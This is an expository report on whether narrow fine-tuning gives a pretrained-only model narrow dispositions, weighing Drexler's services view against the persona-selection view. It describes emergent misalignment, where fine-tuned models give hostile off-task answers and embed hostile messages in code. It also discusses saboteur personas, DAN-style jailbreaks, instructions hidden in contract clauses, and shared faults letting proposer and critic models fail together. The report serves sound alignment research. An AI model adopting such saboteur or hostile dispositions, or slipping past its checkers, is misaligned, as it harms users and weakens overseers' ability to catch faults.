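# Does Narrow Task Data Give a Fine-Tuned Pretrained Model a Narrow Character?

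## Pretrained-only models and what fine-tuning on one task does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. In the first and by far the largest stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict text from web pages, books, academic papers and program code. Later stages, called fine-tuning, train it further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers usually fine-tune commercial chatbots extensively to make them helpful with every sort of request. A developer who just wants to summarise contracts could instead take a model that has only been pretrained and fine-tune it on contract summaries. This narrow fine-tuning, on examples of a single task, clearly changes how the model handles contracts, but researchers disagree about how it affects the model's behaviour on everything else.

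### Models that only continue text

A pretrained-only model has been through only the first stage of training. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the goal of that stage as making the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as probable as possible given the tokens before it. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure does not separate questions from answers, and a list of requests is a plausible document. Someone who types a request for a tiramisu recipe may therefore get back a request for a cake recipe, an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

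Pretraining does not specifically favor correct answers either. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks print wrong answers to explain the mistake, so a pretrained-only model that receives a question followed by the word "Answer" may continue the text as a textbook would, with a wrong answer and then an explanation of why it is wrong.

A pretrained-only model is good at continuing a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from the pretrained-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to predict that ending well, the model has to represent what Linda and David believe and want, and also what the story's implied author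 is trying to do. In this debate, "author" broadly means the kind of writer or process that a model treats as the source of a text.

Researchers get an answer from a pretrained-only model by giving it a document in which an answer comes next. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the prompt is the conversation so far, with no instructions, and it ends after the name of the person whose turn it is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) obtained self-descriptions from pretrained-only models by writing the opening of one and letting the model continue. A pretrained-only model also works as a rough assistant if enough sample conversations (fourteen in one early study) come before the user's request.

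A model described as pretrained-only may already have been trained on instructions and replies. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before the main fine-tuning, and its data often includes such text, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Pretraining text may also contain the output of earlier chatbots, a possibility that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises about Llama and Mistral, two families of downloadable models. Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on two models for this reason. Llama-2-7B (7 billion weights) was the stronger, but nobody outside its developer could rule out instruction data in its pretraining. They also used the weaker OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

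### Instruction-tuned models and chat templates

An instruction-tuned model has had further training, after pretraining, to answer requests as an assistant. Chan and colleagues describe this training as typically having two parts. The model first learns from requests paired with good responses, over a wide range of subjects. It then learns from pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred by people (or another model) and one rejected, and the training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. According to *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, chat models still continue a sequence of tokens just as other language models do. The further training changes which continuations are probable after a request.

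A chat template is the fixed layout that turns a conversation into such a sequence, with special markers where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Hugging Face warns that layouts can differ even between models that share the same pretrained-only ancestor. The markers also mean little to a model that wasn't trained on them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small pretrained-only model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in chat layout, so the comparison with its instruction-tuned sibling had to use plain text.

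If a developer fine-tunes a pretrained-only model on narrow task examples in a template it has never seen, the model learns what belongs after the assistant marker from those examples alone. Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers with the letters A and B, so those conclusions don't depend on the words hinting at a helpful assistant.

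### What the loss measures and what it leaves open

Fine-tuning works on a dataset of *k* pairs, each a prompt *x* and a response *y*. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that fix how the network computes, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the expression after the logarithm is the probability the model gives the example's response after seeing its prompt. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the response given the prompt. For each response, this is a sum over the response's tokens, each conditioned on everything before it, and the prompt's tokens add nothing to the sum. A response token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

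Every term in the formula comes from the dataset. If the dataset holds only contracts, no term concerns a request for advice about a family quarrel, or any other off-task prompt, meaning an input unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Two sets of weights could therefore reach exactly the same loss on the contracts and give opposite advice about the quarrel. Fine-tuning can still change off-task behaviour, because the same weights compute the response to every prompt, and a change that helps with contracts may also alter the advice about the quarrel. The size and direction of that effect depend on what the network learned in pretraining and on the path that training takes through the possible weights. The formula alone gives no more reason to expect a narrow change than a broad one, so either outcome seems to need an explanation, although Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits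 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, writes that a narrow change from a narrow lesson would need none.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains an adapter, the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the model runs on *W′ = W + γBA*, where γ is a constant. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Although an adapter can be detached, it enters the computation on every prompt while it is attached, so using one does not by itself confine the change to the trained task.

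### What "narrow" can mean

Here, a model's character means a stable set of dispositions that shows across unrelated prompts. This definition makno claim about inner experience. Researchers can assess character by sampling many responses to many unrelated prompts and looking for recurring tendencies, such as flattery, caution or contempt for the user. By this standard, a pretrained-only model has little character of its own, because its dispositions vary with the document it is continuing.

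A developer who calls the contract summariser "narrow" might mean either that it cannot do anything else or that its output always takes one form. The first claim can easily be false. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on poems alone, and it still produced recipes on request. But fine-tuning can restrict the form of a model's output. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained-only model on programming examples, and it then answered every question with code.

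The developer might instead mean that the system's dispositions don't extend beyond the task. Only this meaning concerns character, and a system's capabilities and output format are poor guides to its character. The model that answered everything in code looks extremely narrow, yet when its training examples were insecure and the researchers recast their questions as programming tasks, some of the code contained hostile messages. Conversely, a system that can write both recipes and summaries may not show a consistent disposition across the two.

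### Emergent misalignment and the usual test

Much of the evidence about dispositions comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful or hostile answers to off-task prompts after narrow fine-tuning on flawed or harmful data. Betley and colleagues first saw it in OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on insecure code and 0% before. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. Both the prompt and the harmful content of the answer must lie outside the training domain, and the answer must reflect a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of competence. Under this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice does not show emergent misalignment just by giving more of it.

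The usual test consists of eight open questions about a wish, boredom, philosophical thoughts about AI, making money fast, ruling the world, a dinner party, gender roles and a user who has had enough of their husband. The tester samples many answers to each question. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, took 50 per question, or 400 for each condition. A second language model, often GPT-4o, acts as judge and gives every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. Nadaf explains that the coherence floor is meant to keep degenerate text from scoring as misaligned. Coherence does not measure truth, as the standard instructions to the judge, which Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) print in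 full in *Position*, allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence.

The percentages from this test depend on the scoring rule, the judge and the questions. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from a model trained on flawed legal advice and found a misalignment rate of 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned, and 42.00% if it did. The rate can jump this much because judge models tend to give a few round-number scores. Using an average of all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, gave a rate of 32.71% under both rules. For a model that had learned unpopular aesthetic tastes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. The 20% rate for GPT-4o was measured on the eight selected questions, and Nadaf notes that it was 6% on a wider set of 48. Comparing a fine-tuned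 model with its control, under one judge and one set of questions, is therefore much more reliable than comparing rates across papers.

Domingues and colleagues have built a larger test to avoid some of these problems, with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fine-tuned model, they drop the items that fall within its training domain. In most cases they also train a control on the same prompts with harmless responses. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single percentage is not enough to compare them.

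Even a perfect test of misalignment would measure only part of a model's character. A model fine-tuned to summarise contracts might become pompous or scrupulously careful on every subject and still score zero. A high misalignment rate after narrow fine-tuning is therefore evidence that dispositions have spread beyond the task, but a low rate is only weak evidence that they haven't.

Many researchers, including Betley and colleagues, use "base model" for what this report calls a pretrained-only model, but others use it for whatever model they started from, even if it was already an assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term throughout, though its starting points include Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and other instruction-tuned models. Domingues and colleagues also call their instruction-tuned starting point "base" when they compare it with fine-tuned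 models. The distinction matters because narrow fine-tuning may change an instruction-tuned model's answers by damaging its existing assistant character, which a pretrained-only model lacks. A result from one kind of model therefore may not carry over to the other.

### Two predictions

Suppose a user tells the contract summariser, which is built on a pretrained-only model, that they are bored, or asks what it would do as ruler of the world. The services view expects systems built for bounded tasks to have bounded behaviour and aims. On this view, the training has shaped how the model treats contracts and should not have given it a general disposition that would show in its answer. Domingues and colleagues describe something close to this as the ordinary assumption about fine-tuning, that it changes the task "and little else". On the simulator view, a pretrained model imitates authors and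 fine-tuning shifts which author it imitates, so the answer should resemble what the likeliest writer of those summaries would say, with that writer's other traits. Marks and colleagues turn this into a question to ask of any training example: "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The two views agree about contracts, and they need not disagree about safety, since the likeliest author of careful summaries is presumably a careful lawyer. But only the simulator view predicts that the model should also be careful when it answers a bored user.

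## The case that task data produces a task-bounded system

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report by K. Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the fullest case for the services view. Drexler was arguing against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals across every domain. He finished the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, so he wasn't writing about fine-tuned language models.

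Drexler started from how developers make AI systems. They pick a task, gather data, choose an objective and train a system to do the task. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines such a "service" as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. A service can be extremely capable within those limits. Developing a new service is also a task, so a growing collection of services could eventually do everything a general agent could, even though no component had general aims. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services.

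### Why a bounded task might bound the system

Drexler's main argument is that optimising a system for one task constrains it. He compares this to vehicles, since a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. He says an efficient translation system will likewise never plan a vehicle's path, because off-task abilities use resources and optimisation that penalises resource use will remove them. The argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalises both the resources the system uses and its off-task effects. Drexler thinks AI services naturally meet these conditions, in which case stronger optimisation should make a system safer.

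He also argues that people can know roughly what a network cannot do without understanding how it works. If information is missing from a system's inputs in both training and use, it will be missing from the outputs. Inference can fill in only some of what is missing, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. A system should also reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as theorem proving in a vision system.

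Drexler uses machine translation to argue that a system can learn the broad knowledge a difficult task needs without also acquiring broad behaviour. Translating well requires some grasp of human motives, sport, chemistry and much else, and Google's neural translation system had picked up such open-ended knowledge from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Its multilingual versions seemed to represent meaning in a form largely independent of any particular language. Yet the system only turned one string of text into another. Nobody had to define translation formally, because the training data, the objective and the resource limits implicitly set the task's boundaries. Drexler expected a wide range of other tasks to follow this pattern, but he did not say how wide.

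Translation is a favourable example, though, because the source text fixes most of the output and leaves little room for a disposition to show. A contract summariser has more room because it has to leave things out, and a system that gives advice has more still.

The early replies conceded much of this. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that developers can train many services to be "naturally bounded and myopic", where myopic means focused on the current episode. He doubted that this would hold for an overseer, a service that directs many others through long and complex plans. He also expected agents trained in open-ended simulated worlds to remain unbounded even if people used them as services. Drexler disagrees on that point, arguing in his report that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals.

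Shah also thought it reasonable to expect task-trained systems to be specialised. He still worried about inner optimisers, which are trained networks that search for ways to achieve some goal, possibly one the developer never chose. His main disagreement was that he expected systems trained end to end to outcompete systems assembled from separate services once there was enough data and computing power. Ngo had a similar doubt, arguing that many complex tasks, such as writing the post in which he made this argument, don't divide neatly into subtasks.

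This exchange was mostly about long-term aims, which are separate from character. A summariser could be completely bounded and myopic and still treat a bored user with contempt, because contempt requires no planning. The concessions by Ngo and Shah therefore don't establish that such a system would have a narrow character. A rude answer to a bored user also wouldn't refute Drexler's claim that useful AI doesn't require a unified agent.

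### What Drexler changed for language models

Drexler revisited the report in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years* (2023). He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He kept the services model by moving the specialisation to a later stage, when developers adapt a general model to a task through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or prompts. He described the resulting task focus as "flawed, but bounded".

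He also thought that pretrained-only models have only weak tendencies towards any particular persona. When he used the pretrained-only version of GPT-4, it quickly drifted away from whichever persona it started with, and it was more likely to resemble an internet message board than a person. This is only one user's impression.

Drexler did not find this very reassuring. His *Role Architectures* (2023) notes that a model without goals can still readily play a deceptive or power-seeking character, including the hostile AIs in stories from its training data. He cited Sydney, the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and DAN, a prompt users wrote to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, as evidence that the alignment methods of the time could fail badly.

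Drexler's proposed solution depends less on the model than on how people use it. In a role architecture, each model has a role with "designated inputs and action spaces" and performs each task as an independent episode, normally with no memory of earlier ones. Some models propose plans and others evaluate them. People choose among the plans, and the system carries out the chosen one in small steps that remain open to revision. Drexler intends the whole arrangement to work even if its models usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

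Drexler's more recent essay, *The Resource Frame* (2026), describes "responsive agency" as the default for current AI, meaning that systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a prompt or a role. It also describes what he calls the mimicry channel, through which models learn patterns such as the pursuit of power from human writing and can deploy them "when context activates them". Because these patterns depend on context, he considers them easier to modify than an animal's survival drives.

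### Two claims and what would refute them

Drexler's work gives two separate reasons to expect bounded behaviour from a fine-tuned model. The training claim is that training on a single task makes the model's dispositions narrow. The containment claim is that the surrounding system supplies only task inputs and uses only task outputs, so any off-task dispositions stay idle. The 2019 report draws on both, while *Role Architectures* relies mostly on containment. The training claim implies that the contract summariser has no general disposition, whereas under the containment claim it may well have one that users never encounter because they can't talk to the model.

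A fairly simple experiment could refute the training claim. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a pretrained-only model on the same task, using datasets that differ only in what they suggest about the author, and then give both copies and the original model many unrelated prompts. If the two copies showed consistently different dispositions, the task data would have shaped more than how the model does the task. A loss of ability, or a habit of answering everything in code, would not count as a difference in disposition. One clear result would refute the claim that narrow training always gives narrow dispositions, but researchers would have to test many tasks to learn whether it usually does.

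A test of the containment claim has to cover the whole service, because the claim already allows for bad answers to off-task prompts. Researchers could build two versions of the summariser, one around a model that gives hostile off-task answers and one around a matched control, and run the same realistic stream of documents through both. If the summaries that reached readers were more harmful with the first model, the surrounding system would have failed to stop the model's disposition from affecting the output.

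In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that his opponents must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some ways of building it avoid the problem. That seems fair in a debate about what is possible, but a developer using the ordinary fine-tuning recipe needs to know whether that recipe avoids the problem.

### Does training narrow the dispositions?

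The ordinary fine-tuning loss doesn't measure off-task behaviour, so it doesn't meet Drexler's condition that off-task effects be penalized. It doesn't penalize the use of resources either, and dropping an off-task ability would save almost none. The fine-tuned model has at least as many weights as before, and it does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not it can also write recipes. This is presumably why Hewitt and colleagues' poem-trained model could still write them. Keeping an off-task disposition likewise takes little or no extra computation.

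Narrowness would therefore have to come from the training method or the starting model. Some methods come much closer to Drexler's conditions. A developer could train a small network from scratch on the task alone, as Google did with its translation system, or transfer the relevant skill from a large model to a small one. Drexler's 2023 update cites work in which much smaller task-specific models outperformed large language models. A developer could also add an explicit penalty for changing off-task answers. These are all design choices beyond the task data, so evidence that they work would not show that task data alone is enough to make a model narrow.

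The claim about training may have more support if the starting model has only been pretrained, because fine-tuning would not have to remove an existing character. If training on contracts left everything else as it was, the summariser would answer a bored user in whatever voice the prompt suggested, and its only stable dispositions would be the ones it showed when summarising contracts.

This depends on the new dispositions being tied to context, as Drexler describes for mimicry. A prompt's influence ends with the episode, but the changes from fine-tuning persist. Training could make a careful, lawyerly voice more probable only when a contract is present, or more probable everywhere. Drexler's observation about weak personas is compatible with both outcomes. A model without a firmly established persona might stop sounding like a lawyer as soon as the subject changed, but very little training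 might also be enough to give it one persona permanently. The training claim seems to depend mainly on which of these happens, and Drexler's arguments don't resolve that.

### Do off-task dispositions stay idle?

The containment claim has the advantage of not depending on what happens inside the network. A summariser that has no memory or internet access, and can only return text to a lawyer, could do little to act on any views it had about ruling the world.

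A service built for contracts will also receive angry emails and scanned letters, and someone may hide instructions to the AI in a clause. According to Drexler, public chatbots are vulnerable because everyone uses them for every purpose, which gives attackers a vast range of possible inputs. A narrow service gives them a much smaller range, but a filter that accepts only contracts still has to classify the text it receives, and it will sometimes be wrong. Restricting inputs also achieves less than it did for the systems Drexler described in 2019, because a pretrained model already has broad knowledge in its weights. The restriction limits only what the model can find out about the current case.

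A disposition can also show within the task. A summariser with a general tendency to please might soften a clause that the client would not want to read, even in an ordinary contract. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model put hostile messages in the programs it wrote, and restricting its output to code would not have kept them out. Drexler's 2019 report cites the chatbot XiaoIce as a case of AI absorbing human attention. Its training objectives included supportive emotional relationships and the longest possible conversations, so it absorbs attention by performing its task well.

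In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai raised a more extreme case, in which a planning service is asked for a plan to cure cancer. Dai saw no reason why being bounded would prevent the service from proposing a plan that caused human extinction. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan and not to the service, which he thought would make them easier to find and fix, though he admitted he couldn't really say why. His reply is fairly convincing if people read the plan before anyone acts on it, but Dai was imagining a developer who had removed that step to save time.

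To catch failures within the task, Drexler proposes having other components check the work. This protects against a fault only if the checker doesn't share it. His 2019 report lists similarity between components, such as shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that make collusion easier, and recommends diverse critics for that reason. Yet *Role Architectures* suggests that a single model could fill all the roles, with only a change of prompt between similar ones. If narrow fine-tuning had given that model a general disposition, the proposer and the critic might both have it, and they could make the same mistake without colluding. This kind of containment would then depend partly on the claim that task data produces a task-bounded system. A developer who doubts that claim would do better to build the critic from a separately trained model.

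## The case that fine-tuning selects a probable author

On the simulator view, a pretrained-only model already contains rough models of many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning selects among them. Task data should therefore affect much more than the task, because they carry information about who would have written them.

### How the idea developed

Marks and colleagues stated this view most fully in February 2026, but they don't claim it is original. They cite two works from 2022 for the point that predicting human text requires models of agents, *Language Models as Agent Models* by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas and an essay by a pseudonymous writer, janus. Janus distinguished a simulator from the things it simulates. A network trained on text is a little like the laws of physics, which apply equally to rocks and to people with opposite aims. A character in the text can have goals that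 the network doesn't have, and the character disappears when the scene changes.

That account was mainly about prompts. Scott Alexander applied it to training in January 2023, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had thought that ChatGPT's training had stopped it from being a simulator. He came to think that punishing a model for simulating bad characters makes it simulate good ones, and that ChatGPT now simulated only one character, the helpful assistant. On his account, training can set a model's character for every conversation, rather than for just one as a prompt does.

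In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked where that assistant's traits came from. Developers had described the character in little detail, and early models' pretraining data contained no such assistant to copy. Later models could fill in the gaps partly from what people had written about chatbots. One reader of the essay argued that many possible characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave acceptably throughout training, and that the pretraining text affects which one the model ends up with. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with almost all of the essay but doubted that writing about future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

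In the discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist argued that developers are always creating a character with some set of traits, whether or not they think of it that way. He imitated a developer who hasn't noticed this: "It'll just be a service you type questions and stuff into". His argument directly challenges the services view, although he was discussing general assistants, not single-task systems.

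Marks and colleagues call this idea the persona selection model and state it in terms of probability. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, the characters it can simulate. Each training example is then evidence that shifts weight toward the personas that would have given its response. The result is also a distribution, so chance and the current conversation still affect which persona appears. Their account doesn't require the assistant to be one coherent character, and it allows for training to teach new skills. For example, nobody in the pretraining text used Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that format later.

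They were explaining general-purpose assistants, but they also discuss a stricter claim, "fine-tuning = conditioning", that applies to any fine-tuning of a pretrained-only model. According to this claim, the model has implicit hypotheses about the context of a prompt, such as what sort of author wrote it, and fine-tuning reweights them roughly as Bayes' rule would. They consider the claim somewhat too strong.

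### Why training might reuse an existing author

Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect fine-tuning to reuse mechanisms the model already has, rather than build new ones that only do the task. To predict text by many different people, a model has to represent many combinations of goals, beliefs and habits, and training can adapt this ability to new purposes. A knowledgeable, helpful person could also plausibly write the examples used to train assistants. Finally, they think deep learning probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates.

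The comparison with forelimbs is only an analogy, and they describe this part of their discussion as especially informal. They also say that researchers have a very poor understanding of how much fine-tuning just draws out what a model already had. One study they cite found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. But a model can learn a new skill without acquiring a new disposition, so even the chess result is compatible with the simulator view.

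The case for reuse is weaker when no plausible writer would have produced the data. Marks and colleagues give the examples of industrial sensor readings, genomic data, and text that decodes into the motions of robotic arms. The case is much stronger for contract summaries, because the pretraining text probably contains many of them.

### The formula

Let *a* be a possible author and *D* a dataset of *k* examples, each a prompt *x* and a response *y*. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the author after seeing the data:

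$$P(a \mid D) \propto P(a)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid x_i, a)$$

The first term, *P(a)*, is the prior, the author's probability before fine-tuning. Each term in the product is a likelihood, the probability that this author would give that response to that prompt. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each author's result by the total for all authors makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The negative logarithm of the product of the likelihoods, divided by *k*, is the fine-tuning loss a model would have if it always wrote as author *a*. An author who fits the examples better therefore gives a lower loss. The prior enters only once, however many examples there are, so with enough data an author with a very low prior can become more probable than one who fits the examples less well.

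To predict the answer *y′* to an off-task prompt *x′*, the idealised model averages over the authors:

$$P(y' \mid x', D) = \sum_a P(a \mid D)\,P(y' \mid x', a)$$

A narrow task can have broad effects through this second step. The contracts affect how much weight each author has, and each author has some way of answering a bored user.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on programming tasks in which every response contains an unexplained security flaw, and there are three possible authors. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a helper has a prior of 0.949 and puts such a flaw into 2% of responses. A careless programmer has a prior of 0.05 and does so 30% of the time. A saboteur has a prior of 0.001 and does so 95% of the time.

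| Flawed examples | Helper | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 54.3% | 42.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 77.8% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 33.2% | 66.8% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

The helper is still the most probable author after one flawed example, but after two the careless programmer is. Careless programmers are fifty times as common as saboteurs, but each flawed example multiplies the odds of a saboteur over a careless programmer by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. After four examples the saboteur is about twice as probable as the careless programmer, and after ten about 2,000 times as probable. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggests counting such evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. The saboteur starts 5.6 bits behind the careless programmer and gains about 1.7 bits per example.

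The services view requires a fourth author, who sabotages this kind of task and is helpful everywhere else. Suppose this author has a prior of 0.000001 and the same 95% chance of producing a flaw. The general saboteur starts out 1,000 times as probable and stays so after any number of programming examples, because the examples are equally likely under both authors. With task data alone, their relative weight therefore depends entirely on the prior, but off-task data could change the ratio. If the general saboteur answered ordinary questions helpfully only half the time and the task-only saboteur always did, ten helpful off-task answers would make the two about equally probable.

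On the simulator view, then, how narrowly fine-tuning changes a model depends on how common narrow authors are. People who sabotage programs but are otherwise kind may be rare. Lawyers who are meticulous about contracts and careless about everything else are not obviously rare, and if they are common, the formula gives little reason to expect a model fine-tuned to summarise contracts to be meticulous with a bored user. The view predicts broad change most strongly for traits that people rarely confine to their work.

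The formula also explains why changing the prompts might matter even if the responses stay the same. Suppose each user asks for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class about security. The helper's likelihood then rises from 0.02 to 0.95, because a helpful person would normally comply. Even if the saboteur complies just as often, the helper keeps its original lead of 949 to 1 through any number of examples. The educational control, covered in a later section, is based on this reasoning.

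### Why fine-tuned models aren't consistent

After 1,000 flawed examples, the odds in favour of the saboteur over the careless programmer would be about 10<sup>499</sup> to 1. Real fine-tuning datasets often contain thousands of examples, yet the models don't consistently behave like a hostile author. The instruction-tuned GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions only 20% of the time, so the simple version of the argument must be missing something.

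Part of the gap may arise because answers could vary even if the model were certain who the author was. A saboteur might conceal their hostility or have nothing hostile to say about a dinner party. Marks and colleagues also list sarcastic or subversive authors among the explanations for insecure code, and such people would presumably answer off-task questions in different ways. A misalignment rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns the saboteur a probability of 20%.

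Several authors may also fit the task equally well. If task-only saboteurs were four times as common as general ones, and general ones always gave hostile answers, the model would be hostile off-task 20% of the time, however much task data it was trained on. The worked example assumed the opposite, that task-only saboteurs were 1,000 times rarer than general ones. Neither ratio comes from measuring a model, so the formula could too easily be made to match the observed rate.

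The formula also assumes that one author wrote the whole dataset. Pretraining data come from many authors, and a model could treat a fine-tuning dataset the same way. Suppose half the programming examples are flawed and half are sound. The careless programmer is the best single author, giving a pair with one of each a probability of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. But a roughly equal mixture of helpers and saboteurs produces flaws half the time and gives the pair a probability of 0.25. More data of this kind would favor the mixture further, and off-task answers would still be split between helpers' and saboteurs' answers. A mixture can't fully explain the insecure-code results, because every response in that dataset contains a flaw.

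Context may matter more, because an off-task prompt is itself evidence about the author, so the weights in the second formula should depend on *x′* as well as on *D*. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why a long prompt full of examples of compliance can make an assistant comply with requests it would normally refuse. Similarly, a question about boredom might give substantial weight to an author who had almost none on programming tasks.

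A model could also behave narrowly without a rare author by switching between authors according to context. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a dishonest version of Alice. It could also use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob for the Olympics, in which case neither persona lies. Similarly, a model could use the saboteur for programming and the helper for everything else. It would behave like the task-only saboteur, though both of its authors already existed. The worked example's prior of one in a million describes how rare a task-only saboteur is, and may be a poor guide to how easily training can produce the switch.

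This is probably the best reply to the services view. One commenter under the post says training such conditional shifts is extremely easy, because pretrained-only models already change persona with context. But ordinary task data don't require a switch, since they contain no examples of how to behave elsewhere. Whether training produces the switch or makes the saboteur more probable everywhere depends partly on which change is easier for the network to make. Later sections cover the evidence on that.

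### Gradient descent is not Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning changes the weights by gradient descent, without directly calculating any of these probabilities. Each small step goes in the direction that most reduces the loss nearby, and training stops when the developer ends the run. A toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network had one adjustable number for each author and turned these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its number. A gradient step on one example would then change each author's number in proportion to the author's Bayesian probability after the example minus the probability before it.

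In the worked example, the first flawed response raises the careless programmer from 5.0% to 42.9% and the saboteur from 0.1% to 2.7%, so the first gradient step would raise the careless programmer's number about fourteen times as much as the saboteur's. Bayes' rule shrinks the careless programmer's relative lead from the first example, whereas gradient descent initially widens it, and a short training run could end before the saboteur catches up. A real network doesn't contain a list of authors, but the toy model shows that a rare author can fit the data best and still gain probability slowly.

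A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post makes a similar point. The commenter uses "measure" for how common or simple an author is in the model's representation of the world, and "metric" for how far training must move the weights to reach that author. The commenter expects fine-tuning to involve as little learning as possible and to favour authors who are both common and close to the starting model. This would explain why the same data could affect a pretrained-only model and an instruction-tuned one differently, since the two start with different weights.

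The commenter illustrates this with a fictional assistant named John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. A model that has read many documents about John and then learns to say it likes the beach should also become more likely to say it likes football. The commenter proposes adding Sam, who likes the beach but prefers basketball and Dutch golden age art, and varying how many documents describe each character. Researchers could also train on John first and Sam second. Testing the effect of order would be useful because exact Bayesian inference from a fixed set of documents gives the same answer in any order, while a model trained by gradient descent might end up closer to the character it learned last.

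Another commenter argues that fine-tuning can approximate Bayesian reasoning but usually gives each new document more weight than a document had in pretraining. Mixing in some pretraining data reduces this imbalance. A third quotes *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, which supposes that a pretrained model has circuitry for simulating authors, with the author's properties as inputs, and that training then makes some of those inputs permanent. This would explain how a disposition could outlast the prompt that once elicited it, though the scenario doesn't present it as a finding about real networks.

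Imperfect inference doesn't always make the effects of training narrower. Marks and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message offering two tasks, to be chosen by a coin flip. Heads meant answering a question about the probability of rolling seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the flip. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of the tasks and the sides assigned to them, Claude typically favoured the side assigned to the task it preferred as an assistant. The pretrained-only model usually gave each side about 50%.

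Marks and colleagues consider "fine-tuning = conditioning" too strong, partly because training a model to predict how a helpful assistant responds should give it no information about how a user's coin lands. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits become more probable in all of the model's text. If that is right, a disposition learned for one role can spread to text that the role's author didn't write, which would be worse for the services view than the idealised formula suggests.

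### Could the theory explain any result?

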